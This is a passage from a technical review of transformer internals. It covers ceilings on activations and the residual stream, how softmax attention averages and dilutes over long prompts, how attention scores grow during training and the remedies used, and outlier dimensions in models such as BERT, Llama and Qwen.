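A ceiling of 64 would matter a great deal if ordinary text regularly produced values of 50. For a rough comparison, suppose that the normalised state points in a random direction and that a neuron's weight vector has length 1. Emadi (2026), in *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, proves that a random vector of length 1 has, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length in any given $k$-dimensional subspace. A single direction has $k = 1$, and the normalised state has squared length $d$. The mean squared projection is therefore

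$$d \times \frac{1}{d} = 1.$$

A projection typically has a magnitude of about 1, and its maximum is 64. When a gate multiplies two projections, the product is also typically around 1 or less, but its maximum is in the thousands.

Large random projections are extremely rare. By an inequality that Emadi uses, the chance of a projection of size $s$ or more is at most $2e^{-s^2/2}$. For $s = 32$, half the ceiling, that is about $10^{-222}$. Thompson and colleagues searched a sample of 500 million tokens for natural maxima. Among that many random states, the highest projection would be around 6.

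When the projection is 6 out of a possible 64, the state is nearly perpendicular to the weight vector $w$, at an angle of 84.6 degrees. Turning the state just 5.4 degrees closer to $w$ doubles the projection to 12. Even a projection of 32, half the maximum possible, requires an angle of only 60 degrees. An optimised prompt could therefore greatly exceed a neuron's natural maximum while leaving the state far from aligned with $w$, and normalisation would not prevent this. Whether any prompt can turn the state by those few degrees depends on the embeddings and on all the earlier blocks.

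Training shapes both the states and the weights applied to them, so real states don't point in random directions, and one would expect them to align with the weights better than chance. Emadi measured this alignment in Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model with $d = 4{,}096$, on 718 tokens of ordinary text. The attention keys in each layer depend on 1,024 dimensions of the normalised state. A random state would have 25% of its squared length in those dimensions. The measured share was 94% at the first layer, and the median across all layers was about 39%.

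For an average direction among those 1,024 dimensions, this raises the typical projection from 1 to about 1.9 at the first layer and to about 1.2 at the median, both still far below 64. Individual neurons could respond much more strongly, because an average over 1,024 directions can hide a few with very large projections. The measurement also concerns attention keys, so it only suggests what to expect of feed-forward weights.

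### A ceiling on the residual stream

Nothing rescales the residual stream itself in a pre-norm model, so any ceiling on it has to come from the updates. Following them back to the start, as Sun and colleagues do, gives

$$H_{i+1} = H_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_j)).$$

The stream at a token is that token's embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Each term in this sum is bounded, although no single operation bounds the sum itself.

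For a feed-forward block, write $s_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{out}}$ for the largest factors by which its two weight matrices can lengthen a vector, with the gain included in the first. Mathematicians call such a factor the spectral norm of the matrix. The common nonlinearities never make a number larger in size, so without biases an ungated block satisfies

$$\|F(n)\| \le s_{\mathrm{out}}\, s_{\mathrm{in}} \sqrt{d}.$$

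If both factors are 5 and $d$ is 4,096, the block can add a vector of length at most 1,600. A gated block has two input matrices, and its limit is $s_{\mathrm{out}}\, s_{\mathrm{gate}}\, s_{\mathrm{up}}\, d$, which is 512,000 if all three factors are 5. An attention block also has a limit, because it averages vectors of limited length.

Let $B_j$ be the ceiling for block $j$ and $e$ the token's embedding. The length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths, so

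$$\|h_{i+1}\| \le \|e\| + \sum_{j=1}^{i} B_j.$$

No prompt can push the stream beyond this, whatever its length or content. No single coordinate can exceed it either.

The bound grows with depth much more slowly than the corresponding bound for a ReLU network. In the convolutional example of the previous section, the bound was multiplied by five at every layer because each layer's worst case became the next layer's input. Layer normalization rescales the input to each block to length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain, however long the stream has become, so the blocks' ceilings add up instead of multiplying. Sixty-four ungated blocks with a ceiling of 1,600 each could contribute at most 102,400.

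A ReLU network's activations can grow without limit if its input does. In a pre-norm transformer, multiplying the embeddings by a factor $t$, which no user of a text model can do, changes the bound on the stream's length to $t\|e\|$ plus the same sum of $B_j$ as before. The stream can still grow without limit, but only because the additive shortcut carries the embedding along unchanged. As $t$ increases, the blocks' contributions become negligible beside the embedding, and the normalized input to every block comes to depend on little more than the direction of $e$.

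### How the stream grows with depth

The ceiling limits the worst case. The stream's usual length depends on the typical size of the updates and on how they line up with the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, start from a stream of length 1 to which every block adds an update of length 1. If each update is perpendicular to the stream, the squared lengths add, and after $l$ blocks the stream has length

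$$\sqrt{1 + l}.$$

If every update points along the stream, the length is $1 + l$. After 64 blocks, the stream's length would be about 8 with perpendicular updates and 65 with aligned ones. The stream would stay short only if the updates consistently pointed against it, which Figliolia and Millidge consider unlikely in a space with so many dimensions. Early in training, updates tend to point along the stream, because a block's output often resembles its input.

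Without normalisation, the size of each update would be proportional to that of the stream, so the growth would compound. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions about the weights, each step then multiplies the variance of the coordinates by a factor of $1 + c$. If each update has as much variance as the stream it is added to, then $c = 1$, and 64 steps lengthen the stream by a factor of $2^{32}$, or about four billion. With normalised inputs and updates of constant size, 64 steps lengthen it by a factor of 8.

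In trained models, updates don't stay a constant size. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that to overwrite what earlier blocks wrote, a block needs an output about as long as the stream, whose length is about $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ independent updates of length 1. Later blocks therefore need larger outputs, which lengthen the stream further. Training usually penalises large weights, so the paper suggests that the larger outputs probably come from the gain in layer normalization, the step that is supposed to control size.

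The stream lengthens with depth in pre-norm transformers, which *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls well known. Figliolia and Millidge measured how large the effect can become by training standard models and a variant in which each block can add only the part of its output that is perpendicular to the stream, with its length set relative to the stream's. They trained the models on 50 billion tokens. Each model had 900 million parameters and between 18 and 40 layers, with an attention block and a feed-forward block in each layer. In the 18-layer pair, the standard model's stream was about 120 times as long as the variant's. This ratio compares two trained designs and doesn't measure how close either stream came to its maximum possible length.

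Length also affects how far later blocks can turn the stream. A perpendicular update of length 32 turns a stream of length 64 by about 27 degrees, but a stream of length 640 by less than 3 degrees. The block can't adjust for the difference, because normalization has already removed the length from its input. If two prompts produce streams with the same direction but different lengths, a feed-forward block will therefore add nearly the same output to both, and the resulting streams will point in different directions.

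In the standard models, the total angle through which the stream turned rose less than proportionally with depth, while in the variant it rose roughly in proportion. Figliolia and Millidge see the standard models' slower growth as wasted capacity in the later layers. Ordinary block outputs hardly turn a stream that has already grown long, so a prompt meant to steer the state would have to set the direction earlier or cause unusually large outputs later.

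### Published ceilings and observed maxima

The most direct comparison of a ceiling with observed values concerns attention scores, the numbers that enter the softmax. Emadi wanted to train models in an 8-bit number format that can't represent anything above 448, and so needed to know in advance how large the scores could become. A score is a product of two normalised states with a matrix $M$ between them, which combines the query and key weights. With $d_h$ for the size of a head, it satisfies

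$$|S| \le \|M\|\,\frac{d}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $\|M\|$ is the spectral norm of $M$.

While fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on exam questions, Emadi recorded the highest score at each of the first 100 steps and divided it by the ceiling. The 99.99th percentile of these ratios, practically the maximum for so few steps, was 0.00046, so the scores stayed below about 1/2000 of what the weights would allow. In a layer with the model's average $\|M\|$, the ceiling is around 90,000, and 0.00046 of that is about 41.

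A gap this wide is partly expected, because a score comes near the ceiling only if the query's state and the key's state both line up with the most sensitive directions of $M$. Emadi calculates that, for randomly oriented states in a passage of 1,024 tokens, the chance of any score in any head exceeding 2.8% of the ceiling is at most one in a million. The observed scores were far below that level. Llama also rotates its queries and keys according to their positions, but the ceiling Emadi can prove for such models is at least as high as the one used here, so the proven gap is no smaller. However, these scores came from ordinary text, and nobody was searching for inputs that would raise them, so the ratio is little guide to the largest score a prompt could produce.

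In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) calculated upper limits on the size of the internal states at each layer of models with 145 million parameters. They removed layer normalisation and instead limited how much each weight matrix could lengthen a vector. In their strictest model, the root mean square of the coordinates never exceeds 1 in any state, which is the same limit on length that RMSNorm imposes before the gain, yet the largest single activation they observed was 14. A fixed length evidently does not force the coordinates to be similar in size. However, this model was much less accurate than an ordinary one, predicting 21% of tokens correctly against 39%.

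The same researchers loosened the limits until a model matched the baseline. For that model, they report a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. The largest activation they report is 160, in a batch of 393,000 tokens. The bound does not limit how large an activation can get, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but they show how quickly a worst-case guarantee can become useless when it multiplies through many layers.

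Nobody appears to have published the ceilings for feed-forward neurons and residual coordinates in an ordinary open-weight model alongside the observed maxima. Observed values alone are easy to find. Qiu and colleagues report residual coordinates above 1,000 at the first token in Qwen3-235B, while the largest value anywhere in the stream of Qwen3-Next was 38.5. Before the gain is applied, a normalised state could contain a value above 1,000 only if it had more than a million coordinates, so values in the stream can be much larger than those in the copy a block reads. Neither figure is enough to tell how close the stream came to its ceiling. The weights of these models are public, and calculating the ceiling for an ungated neuron requires only the length of one weight vector, so the comparison would take little computation.

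## Softmax attention: bounded averages and saturation

A feed-forward block can output a larger vector than its input, but an attention head only averages value vectors, so its output can't be larger than the largest of them, no matter how long the prompt is or how extreme the attention scores are.

### One head, step by step

Suppose a head is about to update a token with query $q$, and let $k_j$ and $v_j$ be the key and value of each token $j$ that it reads. Leaving aside the rotation for position, the score of token $j$ in Llama, as Sun and colleagues write it, is

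$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the size of the head. The softmax weights $p_j$ and the head's output $o$ are then

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad o = \sum_j p_j v_j.$$

Three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 and values $(4, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(-2, 0)$ get softmax weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the output is about $(2.48, 0.73)$. If the first score rises from 2 to 20, the output moves almost all the way to $(4, 0)$, and even a score of 2,000 cannot push it past that point.

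The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output always lies inside the triangle whose corners are the three values. With more tokens the triangle becomes the *convex hull* of the values, the set of all averages that such weights can produce. No average is longer than the longest vector in it:

$$\|o\| \le \sum_j p_j \|v_j\| \le \max_j \|v_j\|.$$

The same holds along any single direction. If the value vectors' projections on a direction range from $-2$ to $4$, the head's output can't project to 5, whatever the scores are. It can at most approach 4, by putting nearly all its attention weight on the token whose value vector projects to 4.

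A different prompt can move the corners of the hull, because the values depend on the tokens and on all the earlier blocks. However, each value is a matrix times a normalised state, so its length is at most $s_V\sqrt{d}$, where $s_V$ is the most that the value matrix can lengthen a vector, gain included. If $s_V$ is 5 and $d$ is 4,096, no value vector is longer than 320. Joining the outputs of $H$ heads multiplies the limit by at most $\sqrt{H}$, and the block's last matrix multiplies it by at most another factor $s_O$. Without biases, the ceiling for the whole block is therefore

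$$s_O\, s_V \sqrt{H d},$$

or about 9,050 with 32 heads and $s_O = 5$. The number of tokens doesn't appear in it.

The attention output can be much shorter than its upper bound. Value vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a head that gives most of its weight to a token with a short value vector adds little to the residual stream. Qiu and colleagues think attention sinks are useful because they let a head add little in this way.

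### Averages and sums

A convolution sums its weighted inputs. If a filter has 27 weights of 0.1, and $m$ of its inputs are 1 and the rest 0, its response is $0.1m$, which rises from 0.1 for one matching input to 2.7 for all 27. An attention head averages its tokens' values. If it spreads its weight evenly over 27 tokens, of which $m$ have the value 0.1 and the rest 0, its output is $0.1m/27$, which is at most 0.1, when every token matches. A longer run of matching tokens wouldn't raise this maximum, whereas a larger filter, or a deeper layer that covers more of the image, could add more matching pixels to the sum.

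Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, encountered this difference when they built a transformer by hand to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A classic feed-forward network for the task first adds up its inputs to get the count $k$. An attention head can only output $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The count is still available because another coordinate can hold $1/n$, which the head computes by averaging a marker that only one token carries, and the next feed-forward block can compare the two. The numbers that block works with become smaller as the string grows.

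Many ResNets also average, taking each channel's mean over the whole image before the final classification. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) notes that his proof about attention, described below, also works for one-dimensional convolutions followed by average pooling. So the relevant difference is between summing and averaging, and convolutional networks sum much more. A transformer can sum too if its designers replace softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Qiu and colleagues report that the outputs of such heads are large at the start of training, and they link this to the instability of sigmoid attention.

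### When one token takes nearly all the weight

Softmax responds only to differences between scores, since adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Suppose that one token's score exceeds the scores of $n-1$ equal others by a gap $g$. Its weight is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-g}}.$$

Solving for the gap gives $g = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The first term grows with prompt length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase, and the second grows with the weight $p$. The derivative of the weight with respect to the gap is $p(1-p)$.

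| Weight $p$ of the leading token | Gap needed, 1,000 tokens | Gap needed, 100,000 tokens | Sensitivity $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 0.001 |

At a weight of 0.99, the softmax is nearly saturated. If the leading token has the value 10 along some direction and the others have 0, the head's output is 9.9, and raising the score further can add at most 0.1. The growth claim fails here even if the score keeps growing.

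Saturation also makes searches harder, because $p(1-p)$ is as small for a token that gets almost no weight as for one that gets almost all of it. For example, suppose a head reads two tokens, one with value 0 and 99.99% of the weight, and the other with value 10. The output is 0.001, and raising the second token's score by one unit adds less than 0.002, so a search that follows the slope has little to follow in that direction. Replacing the first token with one that attracts no attention would lift the output to nearly 10. As with the stalled search on the toy network, a flat slope near the current input doesn't make the higher value unreachable.

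### Dilution in long prompts

The score gap a token needs to get a given weight grows with the length of the prompt, but the maximum score doesn't, so no single token can dominate a long enough prompt. Hahn made this precise by proving that, for a given transformer, replacing any one input token except the last changes the final state at the last position by at most a constant divided by the prompt length $n$.

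The proof begins with the limits on the scores. If every score lies between $-A$ and $A$, a token gets the most weight when it scores $A$ and all the others score $-A$, which gives

$$p \le \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

Replacing a token changes its own state by some fixed amount, but affects every other position only through its small attention weight. Each further layer multiplies this effect by a constant, and the number of layers is fixed, so the total effect on other positions still shrinks like $1/n$. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a single running state, has no such limit, because one changed token can flip its state however long the input is.

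The prompt length at which the theorem starts to matter depends on $A$. With $A = 10$, a single token in a million-token prompt could still take 99.8% of the weight. Emadi's formula gives a ceiling of around 90,000 for scores in an average layer of Llama-2-13B, and with $A$ that large, no conceivable prompt would be long enough. Hahn warns that the result is asymptotic and need not limit practical systems. Whether it does depends on how far apart the scores in trained models actually are.

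In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the spread between each head's highest and lowest score when two of Google's Gemma models read a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. The spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in the 2B model and from 0.09 to 32.74 in the 7B model, with averages just under 6 in both. A head with the 2B model's average spread of 5.69 can give one of 4,000 tokens at most about 7% of its weight. A head with a spread of 14.78 can give it 99.8%, and still 96% at 100,000 tokens. On this text, the typical head therefore cannot avoid dilution at these lengths, but the heads with the widest spreads can avoid nearly all of it. An unusual prompt might also widen the spread, but the study did not test this.

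The same researchers prove that every softmax head in a transformer with a finite vocabulary must eventually spread out its weight as the input grows, provided that the head can attend to the whole input and the rest of the network is continuous. A finite vocabulary has bounded embeddings, feed-forward layers map bounded regions to bounded regions, and an average always lies within the convex hull of the vectors being averaged. The attention scores therefore stay within fixed limits at every layer, however many tokens there are. In a pre-norm model, the fixed length of the normalised states limits the scores directly.

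They also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the softmax when its weights were too evenly spread raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%, and sharpening helps little when the wrong item has the highest score.

A popular remedy is to multiply the scores by $\log n$. A gap of $c$ then becomes $c \log n$, and the leading token's weight becomes

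$$\frac{n^c}{n^c + n - 1}.$$

With $c = 1$ this is about one half at every length, and with $c$ above 1 it rises with length. Chiang and Cholak tested the extra factor on a task that depends only on the first symbol of a string. Ordinary transformers trained only on strings of about 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000, while transformers with the factor were always right. The benefit was smaller in English-to-Vietnamese translation. When the training sentences were short and the test sentences long, the factor raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. When the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, the factor made no significant difference.

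Whether $\log n$ is the right factor depends on how the other scores are distributed. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives it for a simplified model, in which a smaller factor makes all tokens collapse onto one direction and a much larger one makes each token attend only to itself. Other analyses arrived at $\sqrt{\log n}$ or $(\log n)^2$. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) reconciles these results by counting how many tokens score within a given gap of the highest-scoring token. The number of tokens with scores close to the highest matters far more than the total number of tokens. If 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 100,000 score just 2 below the top token, its weight is at most about 0.7%, even if the remaining tokens get no weight. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context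 Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of random keys, in which the keys closest to the query determine the scale.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how dilution affects a head's output. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of 256 documents and a question, then print the code of the document that answers the question. The model chose correctly 95.8% of the time with 500 documents, but 0.2% of the time with 10,000, which is about a million tokens. In the layer where the model settles on the first digit of the code, the relevant document's contribution fell from 0.91 to 0.01 of the attention output's length. The output became only 36% shorter, even though the average had moved to a different part of the hull.

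The larger collections were also inherently harder to search. A conventional search model built on the same network dropped from 95.5% to 20.2%. The relevant document's own scores also declined as the collection grew, so its attention weight fell by more than the increase in competing documents alone would explain. Still, multiplying the scores by a tuned multiple of $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents, raised the model's result from 0.2% to about 17%, which suggests that dilution caused much of the collapse. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, but outsiders can't inspect its attention weights, so dilution is only one possible cause.

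*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens that score far enough below the top score. If $k$ tokens share the top score and every other token scores far enough below it, each of the $k$ tokens keeps a weight of $1/k$ regardless of sequence length.

Dilution is a weak obstacle for someone who writes the whole prompt, because they can keep it short or repeat the important token. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, 100 copies need a score gap of only 11.5 to take 99% of the attention weight between them, the same gap that one token needs among 1,000. Dilution is a more serious obstacle for someone who controls only a sentence in a long document.

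### Scores that grow during training

Gemma's spreads are modest, but scores in other models can be very large. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a maximum score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 24 prompts. Between 26 and 28 heads had scores above 100. These are attention-sink heads, and the paper attributes their scores to learned offsets in the queries and keys. The ceilings above don't include these offsets. The convex-hull bound still applies, so even a head with a score of 4,800 can't output a vector longer than its longest value vector.

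Large scores can disrupt training. *IMU-1* (2026) describes how queries and keys can lengthen during training until the softmax saturates. *QUEST* (2026) suggests that this growth can reinforce itself, because a long key tends to make the related queries lengthen too, and notes that earlier researchers saw scores grow in large vision transformers. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model that predicts missing entries in tables, reports that the scale of the scores grew in longer runs and larger models, and that abrupt jumps in the gradients and training error followed.

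The usual remedy is to normalise each query and key before taking their dot product. In IMU-1 the score becomes

$$\gamma\, \frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)} \cdot \frac{k}{\mathrm{RMS}(k)},$$

where RMS is the root mean square of a vector's coordinates and $\gamma$ is a learned gain. Both normalised vectors have length $\sqrt{d_h}$, so the score can't exceed $\gamma d_h$. In models that keep the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the ceiling is only $\gamma\sqrt{d_h}$, which is 11.3 for a head of size 128 with a gain of 1. A token that reaches this ceiling while all the others score 0 gets 99% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but 45% among 100,000. To dominate the longer prompt, it would need the others' keys to point away from the query, or a larger gain.

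The gain grows in practice. NVIDIA's developers found that normalising queries and keys steadied training, but the learned gains kept rising. They removed these gains, leaving one learned factor per head, and added a penalty on large values of that factor. The growth can also be harmless. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score in a 400-million-parameter model rose slowly and then levelled off.

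The effect of normalising queries and keys also depends on whether heads are normalised together or separately. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that at first normalised the queries of all heads in a layer together, and likewise the keys, as the open model OLMo-3 does. A few heads still produced very large scores, because this method limits only the total across heads. Normalising each head separately, with all other settings unchanged, stopped the growth. The report attributes the problem to the combination of joint normalisation with Muon, a training algorithm that updates the weights of all heads as one matrix.

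Google capped the attention scores in Gemma 2. According to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), each score $z$ passes through $50\tanh(z/50)$, which turns 30 into about 27, 100 into 48, and 4,800 into 50. Attention can still saturate, because two capped scores can differ by up to 100, and a lead of 16.1 over every other score is enough to give one token 99% of the weight among 100,000 tokens.

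A third method, QK-Clip, acts on the weights. When a head's largest score during training passes a threshold, the training program scales down that head's query and key matrices. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language model Kimi K2 was trained with this method, using a threshold of 100. Unlike a tanh cap or a normalisation step, which runs on every input and so limits the scores for any prompt, QK-Clip responds only to scores that occur during training. After training, an unusual prompt could still produce a higher score.

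With ordinary query-key normalisation, a prompt can change attention scores only by changing the directions of queries and keys, not their lengths. Without it, a longer query multiplies all of a token's scores and so sharpens its attention, and a longer key gives its token more weight for every query that already points in a similar direction. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) argues that this length information is useful, and reports lower training and validation loss, in models from 190 million to 7 billion parameters, for a design that encodes the lengths as bounded periodic signals.

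## Outlier dimensions of the residual stream

In trained transformers, the same few coordinates of the residual stream are often far larger than the rest at most tokens, regardless of the text. These *outlier dimensions* differ from massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens and need not be in the same coordinates. When a state's length is fixed, concentrating it in a few coordinates leaves less for the others, so outlier dimensions affect how large the other coordinates can become in a block's input. They also distort most simple measurements of how far a prompt has moved an internal state.

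### Early findings

The first detailed reports were on BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in hidden words in text. Both apply LayerNorm to the output of each block, so the gain and bias act directly on the stream. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) ran 20,000 sentences through the smaller versions, which have 768 coordinates. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of states. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every state, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88%.

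Luo and colleagues attributed these coordinates to the positional embeddings, learned vectors that mark each token's place in the passage. When they trained RoBERTa from scratch without positional embeddings, the outliers disappeared. However, that model had a perplexity (roughly, the number of words its predictions were spread across) of 354, compared with 4.3 for the version with positional embeddings. The outliers might be missing simply because the model had learned very little. Positional embeddings also can't be the general cause, because Llama and similar models have outlier dimensions even though they rotate queries and keys to encode position instead of using positional embeddings. Later layers also seem to keep writing to the same coordinates. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) found unusually large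 weights leading from the attention heads to RoBERTa's coordinate 588 in all 12 layers, and to LLaMA-2-7B's coordinate 1512 in all 32.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled two such coordinates, 308 and 381, in a commonly used copy of BERT by setting their LayerNorm gain and bias to zero in every layer. This changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The model's error in predicting hidden words (cross-entropy) rose from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Disabling such coordinates in RoBERTa raised its error from 1.99 to 7.85. BERT lost 44 points on a test of sentence similarity when the researchers disabled the coordinates after fine-tuning, but at most 2.9 points on any of nine tests when they did so before fine-tuning. The other weights evidently depended on these two coordinates, but a little further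 training could largely remove the dependence.

The coordinates differ from those Luo and colleagues found in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues note that different published copies of the same model have outliers at different coordinates, so which coordinates become outliers seems to depend on chance during training.

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of BERT's outlier coordinates at a token correlated with how often that token occurs in the training text. Disabling the coordinates made the model predict common words more often and rare words less often, and its attention heads stopped concentrating on special tokens and punctuation. This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that word frequency causes the outliers. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, while disabling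 the coordinate harmed word prediction most in the final ones. Outlier dimensions also occur in vision transformers. Disabling two of them in one such model lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, defined outliers precisely so that they could store activations in 8 bits, where a single huge value leaves too few steps for the small ones. They count a coordinate as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. These thresholds are practical, since handling values of 6 or more separately was enough to preserve the model's accuracy, and the percentages let exactly one coordinate qualify in their smallest model. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a passage of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in six coordinates. Zeroing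 the outlier coordinates raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for the same number of random coordinates.

### How one coordinate can turn down the others

Outlier dimensions persist in recent models. Qiu and colleagues found them in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, and call them residual sinks. They can occur without massive activations, as they do in GPT-OSS, which has a learned substitute for attention sinks. These coordinates stay large whatever the input, which suggests that they carry little information about the text. Qiu and colleagues propose that they control the size of the other coordinates after normalisation.

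To see how, suppose that coordinate $k$ of the state $h$ accounts for a share $r = |h_k|/\|h\|$ of its length. After RMSNorm the squared length is $d$, of which coordinate $k$ takes $dr^2$ and all the others together take $d(1-r^2)$. Next comes the gain. Let $G$ be the largest gain in size, and let the gain at coordinate $k$ be at most $\delta G$. The others contribute at most $G^2 d(1-r^2)$ to the squared length of the output, and coordinate $k$ contributes at most $\delta^2 G^2 d r^2$, so

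$$\|g \odot n\| \le G\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \delta^2 r^2}.$$

In one model, most gains were close to 1, but the gain at the outlier dimension fell as low as 0.004. With $\delta$ that small, the last term hardly matters, and the bound is about $G\sqrt{d}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For $r = 0.9$, the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.44. The outlier takes up most of the fixed length during normalisation, which leaves the other coordinates at less than half the size they would have had without it. The gain then nearly removes the outlier before the vector reaches the block.

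A coordinate must be very large to have this effect in a wide model. If the other coordinates of a 4,096-dimensional stream have a typical size of 1, then $r = 0.9$ requires an outlier of about 132. An outlier of 28 would shrink the others by only 8%.

The effect also changes how far a prompt can move the other coordinates. If a neuron's weight vector has length 1 after the gain and has no weight on the outlier dimension, normalisation alone limits its pre-activation to 64, and an outlier at $r = 0.9$ lowers that limit to about 28. A prompt that reduced the outlier from 132 to 85 would bring $r$ down to 0.8 and make every other coordinate of the block's input 38% larger, without changing their proportions. Qiu and colleagues found the outliers stable across ordinary inputs but did not search for prompts that would disturb them.

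### Training without outlier dimensions

The inequality holds for any large coordinate with a small gain, so it cannot show that models use the effect. To test whether they do, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and suppressed the outliers in various ways. The runs with gated attention, in which a learned gate scales the attention output, are the clearest because gating greatly reduces attention sinks and massive activations, leaving mainly the outlier dimensions. Every model in this table has gated attention.

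| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Clip the stream at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Clip the stream at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Replace normalisation with a tanh of each coordinate | 32 | 2.041 |
| Tanh followed by a learned gate | 53 | 1.969 |
| Learned multiplier before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Learned gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

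Clipping at 10 or 100 made training diverge without gated attention, but with it even clipping at 10 did little harm, so most of that fragility came from the attention sinks and massive activations. Replacing RMSNorm with a tanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, prevents a large coordinate from shrinking the others. This nearly eliminated the outliers, as the proposal predicts, and sharply raised the loss. The higher loss alone is weak evidence for the proposal, because a tanh differs from RMSNorm in other ways too. But most of the increase disappeared when a gate gave the model another way to rescale its states.

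The last two rows support the proposal more directly. A learned multiplier before RMSNorm can enlarge a coordinate just before the length is computed, so the coordinate no longer has to be large in the stream. In one model, the multiplier for coordinate 1326 grew to 7.19 while the gain for the same coordinate fell to 0.06, so the outlier had moved from the activations into the weights. Adding a gate after RMSNorm, which can turn coordinates down directly, shrank the outliers further and improved the loss slightly.

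Differences of a few thousandths in the loss could partly be chance, but a drop in the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 is much harder to attribute to chance. Qiu and colleagues do not settle why the rescaling helps training, but their experiments show that models of nearly equal quality can differ several-fold in their largest activations.

### Outliers that the gain creates

A coordinate can also look ordinary in the stream and become an outlier in the block's input. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, examined the normalisation step of LLaMA-13B in two stages. They count a coordinate as an outlier channel if its mean over tokens is more than four standard deviations above the average of all activations and its own standard deviation is below one third. After they removed the massive activations, rescaling the states to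 a fixed length created no new outlier channels, but multiplying by the gain did.

The model's predictions depend on these channels. When Raman and colleagues replaced LLaMA-3.2-3B's gains beyond six standard deviations with the average gain, perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.35. It rose to 11.42 when they replaced all gains beyond four standard deviations, and to 61.95 when they replaced all those beyond two. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen gains never raised it above 8.04.

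The large gains that create outliers and the tiny gains that Qiu and colleagues found apply to different coordinates, so both can occur in the same model. A coordinate with a normalised value of 50 and a gain of 0.006 enters the block as 0.3, while one with a normalised value of 1 and a gain of 10 enters as 10. The coordinate that dominates the stream is therefore almost absent from the block's input.

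The distinction also affects how to read the older experiments by Dettmers and colleagues, who zeroed coordinates at the inputs to the attention matrices. In a pre-norm model, those inputs have already been normalised and multiplied by the gain, so zeroing a coordinate there can't change how much the normalisation shrinks the others in that input. The largest attention weights fell from about 40% to 20% on average, and this drop must have come from removing what the outliers themselves contributed to the scores. In those models, at least some outliers therefore did more than control the size of the other coordinates.

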